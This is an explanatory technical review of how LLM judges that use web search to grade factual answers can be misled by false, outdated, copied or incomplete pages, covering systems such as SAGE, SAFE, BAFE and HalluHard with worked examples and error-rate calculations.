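# How web search can mislead LLM judges: false, outdated and low-quality sources

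## How an automated judge uses web search, and how a page can mislead it

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that grades answers written by another model. Developers began using LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic scores, many of which count the words an answer shares with a sample answer, handle free-form writing badly. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes the judge as a function that takes in the item to grade, the criteria and sometimes a reference (a correct answer supplied in advance). It returns a result, often with an explanation.

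A judge that is given a reference answer mostly has to compare two texts, but in reference-free judging it has to establish whether the answer it is judging is true. Some judges, called search-augmented judges, now do this by sending queries to a search engine and basing their verdicts on the results. Search corrects many errors that come from the judge's own memory, but it can also lead the judge to rely on pages that are wrong, outdated, copied from an unreliable source or not detailed enough to settle the question.

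### Where the verdicts go

The most visible use of automated judges with web search is scoring benchmarks. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests how often models invent facts in conversations about law, medicine, research and coding. Outside coding, its main score is the number of claims a judge marks as ungrounded divided by the number it could check, so any error by the judge directly affects the score.

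Developers can also use a judge's verdicts as scores in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward outputs that score highly. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) sets part of the reward at F/(T+1), where T is the number of factual claims in an answer and F is the number that an automatic checker called VeriScore counts as factual. If the checker passes seven of an answer's ten claims, this part of the reward is 7/11, or 0.64. If it wrongly passes an eighth, the reward term rises to 8/11, or 0.73, and training reinforces the false claim along with the true ones. *EG-GRPO* (2026), a method for training search agents, avoids this risk by giving its judge the correct answer to each question.

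Companies also rely on automatic graders in release reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, warns that graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare its scores directly with those in older cards. The warning concerns safety tests, but it applies equally to factuality scores from a judge.

### What a judge without search gets wrong

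A judge that cannot look anything up has only what it learned in training. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) say this knowledge has predictable gaps in recent events, rare names and specialised fields. They also point out that when such a judge fails, nothing in its verdict shows that it was guessing.

In one of their examples, a model answered that Steve Carell voices the surfer Jack Kahuna Laguna in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. The actor was Johnny Depp, but the judge, a small open-weight model called Qwen3-14B, accepted the answer and called it a well-documented fact. It reversed its verdict when given three search results that all named Depp. Facts that change after training cause similar trouble. *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), which describes an earlier search-augmented judge, notes that judges without search confidently endorse answers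 that have gone out of date.

A judge instructed to be strict still needs evidence. The grading prompt in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) contains only the question and the response, with instructions to fail anything vague, unsupported or unverifiable. The judge has no way to verify claims, so it has to treat unfamiliar ones as unverifiable, which is likely to count against correct answers on obscure subjects.

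### From answer to verdict

Suppose that in August 2026 someone asks a model about the payments company PayPal, and it replies, "PayPal has its headquarters in San Jose, California, and its chief executive is Alex Chriss." A judge would handle this answer roughly as follows.

The judge first splits the answer into atomic claims, short factual statements that it can check one at a time. Here there are two, one about the headquarters and one about the chief executive. In the second claim, the judge has to replace "its chief executive" with "PayPal's chief executive". It also has to include the date of the question, because the claim was true in some years and false in others.

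Next the judge writes a search query for each claim. The search engine returns a list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet, which is a few lines of text from the page. Some judges read only this list. The one in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* searches for the original question and pastes the titles, snippets and addresses of the top results, three by default, into its prompt. Other judges open the pages. The judge that Fan and colleagues built runs up to five rounds of search per claim, with five results a round, and typically opens at most two web pages and one PDF in each round. It then keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. Finally, the judge compares the claim with this evidence and gives its verdict.

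Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested the Chriss claim on a deployed model. They told the model that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether it was accurate that Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal. The model searched PayPal's website once and received 18 results. It opened none of them, answered that the claim was accurate and cited the site. The claim was outdated, because Enrique Lores had taken over as CEO on 1 March. Although the model was answering a user's question rather than grading another model, a judge checking the same claim would go through the same steps.

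The query may have contributed. It included the words "Alex Chriss", and a search for a name tends to bring up pages about that person, whether or not the person still holds the job. (SAGE writes its opening query from the question alone, without assuming that the answer is right.)

Walters and colleagues found that models gave outdated answers more often when they read only search snippets. They gave seven model configurations the same frozen search results. Answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page, against 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it. This difference doesn't prove that opening pages helps, because the models chose when to open them and may not have done so in the harder cases. A follow-up test on 50 sports claims gives stronger evidence. One model, gemma-4-31b, endorsed the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the right page among the results,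 and never when the researchers put that page in its prompt.

Reading more takes time and money, and checking claims by search is already slow. In a comparison of training rewards, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counted about 52 search calls for the FActScore method and 33 for VeriScore. Run one after another, the calculations took 198 and 235 seconds, respectively.

### Four faults in the evidence

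*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) sorts misleading pages by time, relevance and trustworthiness. One of its examples, about who has won Album of the Year most often, can illustrate four faults that matter to a judge.

A page may be false, meaning that it was never correct. For example, the researchers had a language model alter a correct page so that it credited John Hanes with a record six wins. Such a page can lead a judge to pass a wrong answer that matches it or fail a right answer that contradicts it.

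A page may be stale, meaning it was once right but is wrong for the date in question. Before February 2024, Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea were tied at four wins each, and pages from that time are still online. Stale evidence supports answers that are outdated in the same way and counts against current ones.

A page may be unreliable or derivative. An unreliable page comes from a publisher whose statements are poor evidence, even if this one happens to be true. A derivative page repeats another source and adds no independent support, so five sites that copy one article should count as one source. Hu and colleagues made a derivative page more misleading by putting a 2026 date on the old report of the tie, which defeats the simple rule of preferring the newest page. A reliable publisher's page can also be stale. In the PayPal case, few sources have more authority on who runs the company than PayPal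 itself, but the article was out of date, and checking the publisher's reputation would not have caught the problem.

Lastly, a page may be relevant but insufficient. A 2026 page reporting that Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists can be accurate without settling who has the most wins overall, since producers and engineers win the award too. Snippets are often insufficient because the deciding sentence is further down the page, in a table or a footnote. Fan and colleagues describe how a judge may then mark a true claim as unsupported because the supporting passage never appeared, or accept a false one because an ambiguous line seems to support it.

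The evidence on how much damage each fault does comes mainly from models that answer questions. In a test on 144 questions, GPT-5.4-mini scored 70.8% when Hu and colleagues gave it only pages that supported the right answer. Adding stale pages lowered its score by 6.3 percentage points, and adding a mixture of stale and off-target pages lowered it by 15.3. When the mixture also included fabricated and redated pages, the score fell by 27.8 points with web addresses visible and 36.8 with them hidden. These figures don't transfer directly to judges, because a judge also sees a proposed answer, which might help it notice a conflict or might make it more likely to look for agreement.

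### When the page is not to blame

A search can miss good evidence because the query is badly worded or because the search engine ranks an old page above the current one. Even when the search finds the right page, the judge may misread it. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* reports judges that marked a correct answer wrong because the evidence did not contain the answer's exact wording. In SAGE, misreading was the largest category of error, at 32% of a sample of disagreements with human graders.

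Hu and colleagues separate these cases by rerunning the model. They check whether the search returned the necessary information and, if it did not, whether the queries were adequate. Then they give the model only the good evidence. If it still fails, the problem is how it reads that evidence. If it succeeds, they put the other pages back, and if it then fails, those pages misled it. For the two strongest systems they tested, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, most failures arose after retrieval, mainly because of conflicting pages, so better search would not have been enough.

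The answer key can also be wrong. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* includes the question of which North African country's flag is just the colour green. A model answered Chad. The judge accepted this answer from memory, then correctly rejected it after reading a Wikipedia snippet about the plain green flag of the Libyan Arab Jamahiriya. The benchmark's official answer is Libya, but Libya dropped that flag in 2011, and the snippet describes it in the past tense. If the model had answered "Libya" and the judge had accepted it on this evidence, the verdict would have been wrong but scored as correct against the answer key.

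### What wrong verdicts do to a score

A judge makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong answer and a false rejection when it fails a correct one. Let a be the share of wrong answers that the judge passes, b the share of correct answers that it fails, and p the true accuracy of the model under test.

Correct answers make up a share p of the total, and the judge passes 1 − b of them. Wrong answers make up the remaining 1 − p, and the judge passes a of those. Adding the two gives the score that the judge reports:

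observed score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the same relation in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, using terms from medical testing for the judge's sensitivity (1 − b) and specificity (1 − a).

As an illustration, take a judge with a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, and two models with true accuracies of 0.90 and 0.80:

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.865

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.780

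Both scores come out too low, and the gap between the models shrinks from 0.10 to 0.085. The formula can be rearranged as a + p(1 − a − b), so every true difference is multiplied by 1 − a − b, which is 0.85 here. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true accuracy of a/(a + b), about 0.67 for this judge. Below that point, a model's score is too high. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 0.50 would receive 0.525.

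Solving the formula for p gives p = (observed score − a)/(1 − a − b). Estimating the rates a and b requires a sample of answers that both people and the judge have graded.

The calculation assumes that the error rates a and b are the same for both models. If they are, and a + b is below 1, the judge understates the gap between the models but still scores the better one higher. If the rates differ between models, the worse one can score higher. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of a product update that raises true quality from 63% to 65%. The judge passes 5% of bad outputs from either version, but it fails 10% of good outputs from the old version and 13% from the new one. As a result, measured quality falls by 0.25 percentage points. Running more tests would only make this wrong result look more certain.

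*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a much larger reversal in real data, with judges that had no web search. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, yet two judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Web search can also make the rates differ between models, because outdated pages can raise b for a model with current answers and raise a for a model with outdated ones.

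## SAGE: a judge that searches but does not weigh its sources

SAGE is a search-augmented judge for short factual answers. Badshah and colleagues presented it in July 2026 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference. *TALE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) described an earlier version with the same steps and main results. The researchers compared SAGE with human graders, swapped its search engine and sorted 100 of its errors, so there is more evidence about SAGE than about most such judges.

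### Three rounds of search

SAGE uses a single language model, with a different prompt for each step. The model first turns the question into a search query, without seeing the answer being judged. Serper, a commercial service that supplies Google results, returns up to three snippets with their titles and URLs. The model summarizes these and briefly notes any conflict between them. It then writes a reflection that compares the summary with the answer and lists what is still missing. It uses this reflection to write the next query.

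After three rounds, the model reads the accumulated summaries and reflections and returns a verdict of true or false with a short explanation. SAGE always runs three rounds, even when the first search is enough to decide, so each verdict takes three searches and ten calls to the model. With GPT-4o-mini, a verdict took about 26 seconds and cost less than half a cent.

In one example, a model answered that Félix Hernández threw the last perfect game in Major League Baseball, in August 2012. SAGE's first search found that Domingo Germán had thrown one in June 2023. SAGE flagged the answer as outdated in its reflection, searched for perfect games after 2012, and marked the answer incorrect.

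The final prompt includes the summaries but not the snippets or their URLs, so the judge can tell who published a claim only if a summary mentions it. When the evidence is inconclusive, the prompt also allows the judge to pass an answer based on its own knowledge if it is confident. This brings back some of the risk of errors in the judge's own knowledge, which search is supposed to remove.

### How much search helped

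Badshah and colleagues had three graduate researchers grade 1,800 answers, 300 from each of three models on each of two question sets, AmbigQA and HotpotQA. AmbigQA questions have more than one possible reading, and HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents. The models, which also took turns as judges, were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-1.5-pro, all far behind current models.

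The researchers compared each judge with the majority of the human graders using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, if the judge and the graders each pass half of the answers, they would agree on half of them by chance. In that case, a kappa of 0.38 means they agree on 69% of answers, and 0.91 means 95.5%.

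Both figures come from GPT-4o-mini grading its own answers on AmbigQA. Without search, kappa was 0.38. A single search, with three snippets pasted into the prompt, raised it to 0.65. Adding the summary and reflection raised it to 0.74, and three rounds of this raised it to 0.91. On HotpotQA, the same steps raised kappa from 0.38 to 0.58, 0.64 and 0.70. Adding more verdicts without searching helped less. On AmbigQA, a majority vote over ten GPT-4o-mini verdicts gave 0.52, and a panel of three different models gave 0.61.

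Judges without search erred mainly by passing too many answers. GPT-3.5-turbo passed 81% of its own AmbigQA answers when it judged from memory and 64% when it was the judge in SAGE. A GPT-4 grader that had the reference answers passed 67%.

Across all nine pairings of judge and answering model, kappa ranged from 0.57 to 0.91 on AmbigQA and from 0.41 to 0.70 on HotpotQA, so the 0.91 is the best result, not a typical one. The researchers also chose to use three rounds after comparing results on these two datasets, which may have inflated the figure slightly. A fourth round lowered agreement, which they attribute to too many sources filling the prompt with redundant or irrelevant text. Searching more therefore does not necessarily fix weak evidence.

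The human graders could look facts up, but their instructions made the reference answers the primary standard. Kappa therefore measures how closely SAGE reproduces verdicts based mainly on those answers, which can be wrong, as with the question about the green flag.

### Answers that expire

FreshQA, another dataset in the study, tests knowledge of recent events. One of its questions, "Where is EMNLP this year?", is about a conference on language processing. When Badshah and colleagues ran the experiment in 2025, the models often gave outdated locations, while SAGE found the correct one, Suzhou in China. The 2026 conference is in Hungary, so a page about Suzhou that supported a correct verdict in 2025 would now support accepting a wrong answer.

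On FreshQA, the researchers used the GPT-4 grader with the dataset's reference answers in place of human graders. SAGE raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with this grader from 70% to 91% on answers from GPT-3.5-turbo. The reference answers came from a version of the dataset released in December 2024, so some may have been out of date by the time SAGE searched the web in 2025. A judge that found the current answer would then lose marks for it.

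### Changing the search engine

Badshah and colleagues reran the procedure with two other search services, Brave and Tavily. The table shows the judge's agreement with the human graders, measured by kappa, with GPT-4o-mini as both the answering model and the judge.

| Dataset | Procedure | Serper | Brave | Tavily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | One search, no summary or reflection | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
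| AmbigQA | SAGE, one round | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| AmbigQA | SAGE, three rounds | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| HotpotQA | One search, no summary or reflection | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| HotpotQA | SAGE, one round | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| HotpotQA | SAGE, three rounds | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Three rounds of search produced higher agreement than one with every service, which the researchers take as evidence that SAGE's gains are robust. Agreement still depends heavily on the service. On AmbigQA, switching from Serper to Tavily lowered it by 0.21, more than the 0.17 gained from two extra rounds with Serper. On HotpotQA, agreement was slightly lower with a single Tavily search (0.36) than with no search (0.38). The study does not establish whether Tavily returned more false pages, more outdated ones or just less relevant ones.

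Scores from search-augmented judges are hard to reproduce. In *FactSearch*, Fang and Mackenzie (2026) point out that commercial search results can vary with time, location, usage limits and software version, and that outsiders cannot see how the service ranks pages. They call this a "hidden confounding factor" in tests of factuality. If a model's score rises between March and September, the model may have improved, or the search engine may have started returning better pages.

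SAGE was stable over a short period. When its developers repeated the full test on two separate days, macro-F1, another measure of agreement, was the same to two decimal places. Small daily changes in the search results evidently mattered little on AmbigQA and HotpotQA, but neither dataset focuses on facts that change.

FactSearch, Fang and Mackenzie's checker, avoids paid search services by running its own copy of SearXNG, a program that sends each query to several search engines and merges the results. Its operators can fix which engines it uses, but they don't control how those engines rank pages or when their indexes change, so Fang and Mackenzie expect results to vary.

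In their own evaluation on 50 pairs of questions and responses, FactSearch with GPT-4 classified 91.1% of claims correctly, against 84.1% for FacTool, an older checker that used Serper. The FacTool figure comes from a 2023 paper, so the gap mixes the effect of a different search engine with that of about three years of changes to the web.

Saving the search results behind each verdict is more dependable, much as Walters and colleagues froze the results in their experiment. Other researchers can then repeat the test on identical evidence. The saved pages will go out of date, so each question also needs a fixed date.

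### What the error count leaves out

Badshah and colleagues examined 100 cases in which SAGE disagreed with the human majority. They attributed 32% to faulty reasoning, 23% to misunderstanding the question and 15% to incomplete evidence. In another 13%, the judge relied on its own knowledge and invented a justification, and in 7% it failed to resolve conflicting evidence. Badshah and colleagues do not account for the remaining 10%.

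No category isolates false or outdated pages. The conflict category covers pages that disagree with each other, but if every page makes the same false claim, there is no conflict, and the evidence is neither incomplete nor accurate. Such cases might be among the missing 10%, under another heading, or absent from the sample. The analysis therefore does not estimate how often bad pages misled SAGE. It also excludes all cases where SAGE and the graders made the same mistake, because the researchers sampled only disagreements.

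At least one of the labels is doubtful. Asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, a model answered Sarah Michelle Gellar. The search results named Laurie Metcalf and showed no link between Gellar and *Roseanne*. SAGE seems to have been right to reject the answer, but the paper presents the case as a false rejection caused by hallucination.

### Agreement between copies

Badshah and colleagues acknowledge that when several sources agree on an incorrect or outdated claim, "the judge has no mechanism to ...". SAGE does not rate how reliable publishers are. It relies on follow-up searches and on agreement between sources, which is strong evidence only when the sources reached their conclusions separately.

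If three pages each have a 0.2 chance of being wrong about whether a claim is true, and their errors are independent, the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³ = 0.008. A judge that follows the majority is therefore wrong with probability 0.104, about half the error rate of a single page.

If the second and third pages copied the first, all three are right or wrong together, so the majority is wrong with probability 0.2, the same as a single page. This also holds if only two of the pages share a source, because those two always decide the majority.

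Unanimous pages can mislead a judge even more. If three independent pages are each right with probability 0.8, they are all right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and all wrong with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. When they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 0.008/(0.512 + 0.008), or about 1.5%. Three copies of one page always agree and are wrong 20% of the time, so a judge that mistakes them for independent reports will badly underestimate the risk.

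Copying is common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies. They found that 18.9% of the articles had a near-copy at another outlet, mostly because the outlets used the same news agency, had the same owner or bought the same content. The true share is probably higher, since the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and would have left out many matching articles.

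They also tested whether LLM judges discount copied reports. The judges read reports in the prompt instead of searching, and the reports were about invented people, so the judges had no prior knowledge of them. When the judges saw three identical reports from different outlets instead of one, the share of false claims that Llama 3.2 accepted rose from 6% to 71%. For phi4, another small model, it rose from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% with a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 64% to 76%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

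Gemini 2.5 Pro was much easier to fool when three outlets reported a false claim in different words than in identical ones, and it accepted all 80 of the false claims reported in different words. When a note explained that three identical reports were reprints of one wire story, Gemini accepted none of the false claims, but it also rejected every true claim about the invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning, when it should have counted the three reports as one. The note made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4.

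SAGE was not part of this experiment, but its design would make copies hard to recognise. Its summaries reword the snippets and may omit the publishers, so the final judge can lose both signs that the pages share an origin.

One remedy is to remove copies before the judge reads the evidence. In a simulated stream of news, Metales and colleagues used software to group copied reports and showed four judges only one report from each group. The judges accepted 10 to 24 percentage points fewer of the copied false claims and at most 4.2 points fewer of the true ones. The software, which compares text, caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. A second test, which compares names, dates and figures, caught 91% of rewrites by the language model phi4. It caught only 17% of the real articles that came from the same source, because journalists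 usually add details of their own.

Repetition can also override a model's preference for authoritative sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) asked 13 open-weight models questions about conflicting tables of fictional facts. The models generally favoured government sources over social media users. All 13 switched to the user's version when one user's table appeared twice, but they stayed with the government when two users were named above a single copy. An instruction to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases it did not fully restore the original preference. The study tested models that were answering questions, not grading proposed answers.

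### A judge that compares two answers

SAGE grades one answer at a time. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge built at Apple that picks the better of two answers. It first decides whether a tool such as web search would help. If so, it splits each answer into atomic claims, searches the web for each claim and marks it with a tick or a cross, a procedure adapted from an earlier checker called SAFE. The model then chooses between the answers with these marks as input.

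To test the judge on long factual answers, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write two responses to each of 100 prompts, then inserted one to three errors, such as a wrong name or date, into one response of each pair. The judge had to prefer the other response, so guessing would score about 50%. With a simple prompt that asked for the better text, GPT-4o scored 63% without search, and the search-augmented judge scored 81%. With the more elaborate ArenaHard prompt, which has the model write its own answer before comparing, GPT-4o scored 78% without search, and the search-augmented judge scored 80%. Non-expert human annotators scored about 77%, excluding ties.

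The 81% and 80% come from almost the same system. Findeis and colleagues reused the same search-based verdicts in both comparisons and fell back on the simple or elaborate prompt only when the judge found no tool useful, which happened in about 2% of cases. The size of the gain from search therefore depended on how good the judge was without it. A better prompt alone added 15 points, and search then added two more. Giving GPT-4o web search and code tools without the separate checking steps did not notably improve its performance.

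Nothing checks the web results "beyond the LLM's judgement", as Findeis and colleagues put it. The LLM is prompted to judge whether the search results support a claim, with no mention of whether the pages are reliable, so a claim supported by a false page could get a tick. The model that makes the final choice receives the tick or cross but not the page behind it.

This experiment was unlikely to expose that weakness, because the researchers made up the errors themselves and few web pages would repeat them. In one pair, the altered response says the Leaning Tower of Pisa has nine storeys, while the other says it has eight. A search on the tower's height should quickly find pages that contradict the false figure. Mistakes that models make on their own may be harder to catch by searching, since some of them probably come from false statements already online.

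## SAFE, BAFE and HalluHard: judging from snippets or whole pages

Apple's judge uses the claim-by-claim procedure from SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024 to grade long answers. Many later judges were based on SAFE, and Fan and colleagues note that most studies of long answers still use it.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how SAFE works. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, and drops any that seem irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, it writes a Google query, reads the top three snippets and uses them to write the next query. After up to five searches, it decides whether the snippets support the claim. SAFE doesn't open the pages or read the titles of the results.

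### What a snippet leaves out

Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, measured an average of about 24 words per snippet, against 7,054 words for a full page.

In one example from Zhao and colleagues, SAFE checked the claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. His Wikipedia page describes stage work going back to 1964, but SAFE's snippets mostly gave his date of birth, his occupations and a few film titles. Several ended with a note such as "Missing: career plays", which Google adds when a page lacks some of the words in the query. A judge could easily mistake this for evidence that his career included no plays. SAFE wrongly marked the claim as unsupported.

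In another example, SAFE rejected the true claim that the Brazilian film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. Its searches kept returning a snippet that began "75 wins & 50 nominations. Academy Awards, USA." The 50 covers awards of every kind, and "Academy Awards, USA" is the heading of the list that follows, but SAFE read them together and concluded that the film had 50 Academy Award nominations. The extra searches helped little, because the results that Zhao and colleagues print from the first, second and fifth searches are identical.

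The same misreading of the snippet could also lead a judge to accept a false claim, for example if a model had written that the film received 50 Academy Award nominations.

Although both of these errors are false rejections, Wan and colleagues found that SAFE's scores were too high. They compared checkers on 400 long answers, using a score with a maximum of 1 that combines the share of claims supported with how closely the number of claims matches a human count. The average score was 0.792 from human annotations and 0.960 from SAFE.

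False acceptances may not explain all of this gap. Wan and colleagues found 39 problems among 57 claims that SAFE extracted from one answer, including near-duplicates and empty statements such as "The implications are significant." Such claims pass easily, so they could raise the score even if SAFE interpreted every snippet correctly.

### Wikipedia first, then one search

An older checker, FActScore, does not search the web. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) used it to check biographies against Wikipedia. Zhao and colleagues object that it relies on a single page. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, for example, it rejected the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because Flaherty's page doesn't include that information, although the film's Wikipedia page does.

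Zhao and colleagues built BAFE (Bi-level Atomic Fact Evaluation) to combine the two approaches. It first compares each claim with one Wikipedia page and accepts the claim if the page supports it. Otherwise, it runs one Google search and checks the claim against the titles and snippets of the top five results, with the "Missing" notes removed. If a claim fails both checks, BAFE counts it as an error.

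For the *City of God* claim, BAFE's one search returned the same misleading snippet, but also a Wikipedia entry and a trade news report that both listed four nominations. It also returned a fan site that listed the right nominations under the wrong year, 2014 instead of 2004. That error did no harm here, but it could have misled the judge about a claim that included the year.

To compare the three checkers, Zhao and colleagues split 18 biographies written by Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o into 786 claims. Three university students with full internet access judged every claim, and their majority verdict counted as correct.

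| Checker | Evidence | Agreement with annotators | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 69.97% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | Snippets from five Google searches | 84.48% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | One Wikipedia page, then one Google search if needed | 89.31% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

FActScore's figure is low partly because the method was designed to measure whether Wikipedia supports a claim, while these annotators could accept evidence from anywhere on the web.

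BAFE's verdicts matched the annotators' on about 38 more claims than SAFE's did, with far fewer searches. Zhao and colleagues say this is because a Wikipedia page provides more context than a snippet, and because extra searches often return duplicates or distracting text. The second reason fits SAGE's results, where a fourth round of search lowered agreement. But BAFE also reads titles, takes five results per search instead of three, removes the "Missing" notes and skips the relevance filter, so the test does not show how much each change contributed.

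It also covers only biographies, which suit BAFE well. Min and colleagues, who created the task, chose people with Wikipedia pages, so there was always a suitable page to check. For a claim about a new product or a local court case, BAFE might have only its five snippets to judge from.

On well-documented subjects, the choice between Google and Wikipedia may matter less than how much of Wikipedia a judge can search. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google search with a Wikipedia search tool. Its counts of supported and unsupported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82, respectively, but similar counts don't guarantee the same verdict on each claim.

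BAFE's two checks also give every claim two chances to pass. Suppose that the first check wrongly rejects 30% of true claims and the second 20%, that each wrongly accepts 5% of false claims, and that their errors are independent. The combined rates would be:

false rejection = 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06

false acceptance = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975

The second check greatly reduces false rejections but nearly doubles false acceptances. If Wikipedia is wrong, BAFE accepts the error at the first check and never searches for other evidence.

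Overall agreement can hide this trade-off, because most claims in such biographies are true. In a separate experiment, BAFE passed between 90% and 95% of the claims in GPT-4o's biographies. If that rate is roughly accurate, a judge that accepted every claim from GPT-4o would agree with the annotators on at least 90% of those claims. The other two models probably made more errors, but a lenient judge would still have an advantage on this test.

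### What whole pages add

Human annotators also find full documents more useful than snippets. For *Give Me More Details* (2023), 15 annotators compared snippets with source documents for real-world claims. Snippets contained enough information to verify the claim in 46% of cases, and full documents in 82%. However, the documents also contained more irrelevant material, and the gap between documents and snippets was smaller when the annotators had to work out the verdicts themselves. The advantage of full documents fits Walters and colleagues' finding that models gave outdated answers more often when they opened no page.

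Wan and colleagues give an example in which using the full page changed the verdict. The claim was that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore, which uses snippets, retrieved scattered growth figures, mostly for other years, and returned "not enough evidence". Their checker, FaStfact, downloads whole pages and selects the most relevant passages. It retrieved a table of annual sales and refuted the claim, which matched the human label.

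FaStfact's reasoning was weaker than its verdict. It rejected the claim because growth varied from year to year, falling from 59% to 14%, but an average of 27% would allow for that variation. The better reason is that sales rose from 296.65 million to 1,423.90 million in five years:

(1,423.90 / 296.65)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 0.37

Average growth was therefore about 37% a year.

The source was also poor. Eight of the ten passages that FaStfact used came from one round-up of smartphone statistics. The round-up gives 2023 shipments as 43 billion in one place, about 32 times the figure in its own table. A judge that opens the page can find both the right table and the absurd figure.

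Longer evidence is also harder to use. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,913 claims from answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Scores fell when the models had to find the relevant content in longer sources or among several sources. When they had to choose a source themselves instead of reading a given passage, the spread between their scores tripled.

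Even full pages don't always provide enough evidence to judge a claim. Niwa and colleagues asked human annotators to judge each claim as of a given date, using pages from a fixed list of accountable publishers. In the final labels, 29% of the 1,913 claims still had too little evidence, although all but two had at least one page to check.

### HalluHard's judge

Fan and colleagues designed their judge for the HalluHard benchmark to fix SAFE's dependence on snippets. They instruct the models they test to cite sources for factual statements, so the judge has a particular document to look for.

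A planning model decides after each search whether the evidence is enough, so the number of searches varies. GPT-5-mini then gives the verdict from the passages closest in meaning to the claim. If GPT-5-mini can't decide, the judge passes the claim to a model that runs its own web search.

The judge checks whether the cited source exists and matches the details given, and whether it supports the claim. In one example, a claim cites a real paper about SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but describes the questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that do not change over time. Although the reference is correct, the paper does not support the claim, so the judge counts the claim as a hallucination.

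The second check matters because a citation alone is weak evidence. In 2023, Min and colleagues examined biographies from the search-based chatbot Perplexity AI and found citations on 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones. HalluHard's results for research questions show a similar problem in newer models. Web search reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims with failed references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% of its claims still failed the content check, down from 73.8%.

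Under the judge's prompt for legal claims, a reference fails if any detail in a full citation is wrong, and the claim then automatically counts as a hallucination. The judge must also fail a claim that its source only partly supports.

Fan and colleagues report a dispute over one such detail, the page range of a 1992 physics journal article. A model cited the pages as 637 to 644. The judge found records listing the last page as 645 and rejected the reference, but the human verdict was to accept it. If the judge applied the legal prompt's rule here, the one-page difference would be enough for it to label a claim a hallucination, even if the article fully supported that claim.

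To test the judge, two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took about ten hours. Fan and colleagues then compared the students' consensus with the verdicts of three automatic judges, including an OpenAI model with web search.

| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| The two students with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
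| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI's web-search judge with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |

On about 120 claims, the three-point lead over OpenAI's judge on content amounts to three or four claims. Suppose the two judges disagreed on ten claims and HalluHard's was right about seven. Ten coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time. The lead over SAFE is about seven claims, which is stronger evidence but still not much. All the claims also come from ten answers in one domain, so one unusual answer could noticeably change the results.

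The judges could score higher than the students' rate of agreement with each other. If the consensus left out claims on which the students disagreed, the judges faced an easier set than the students did.

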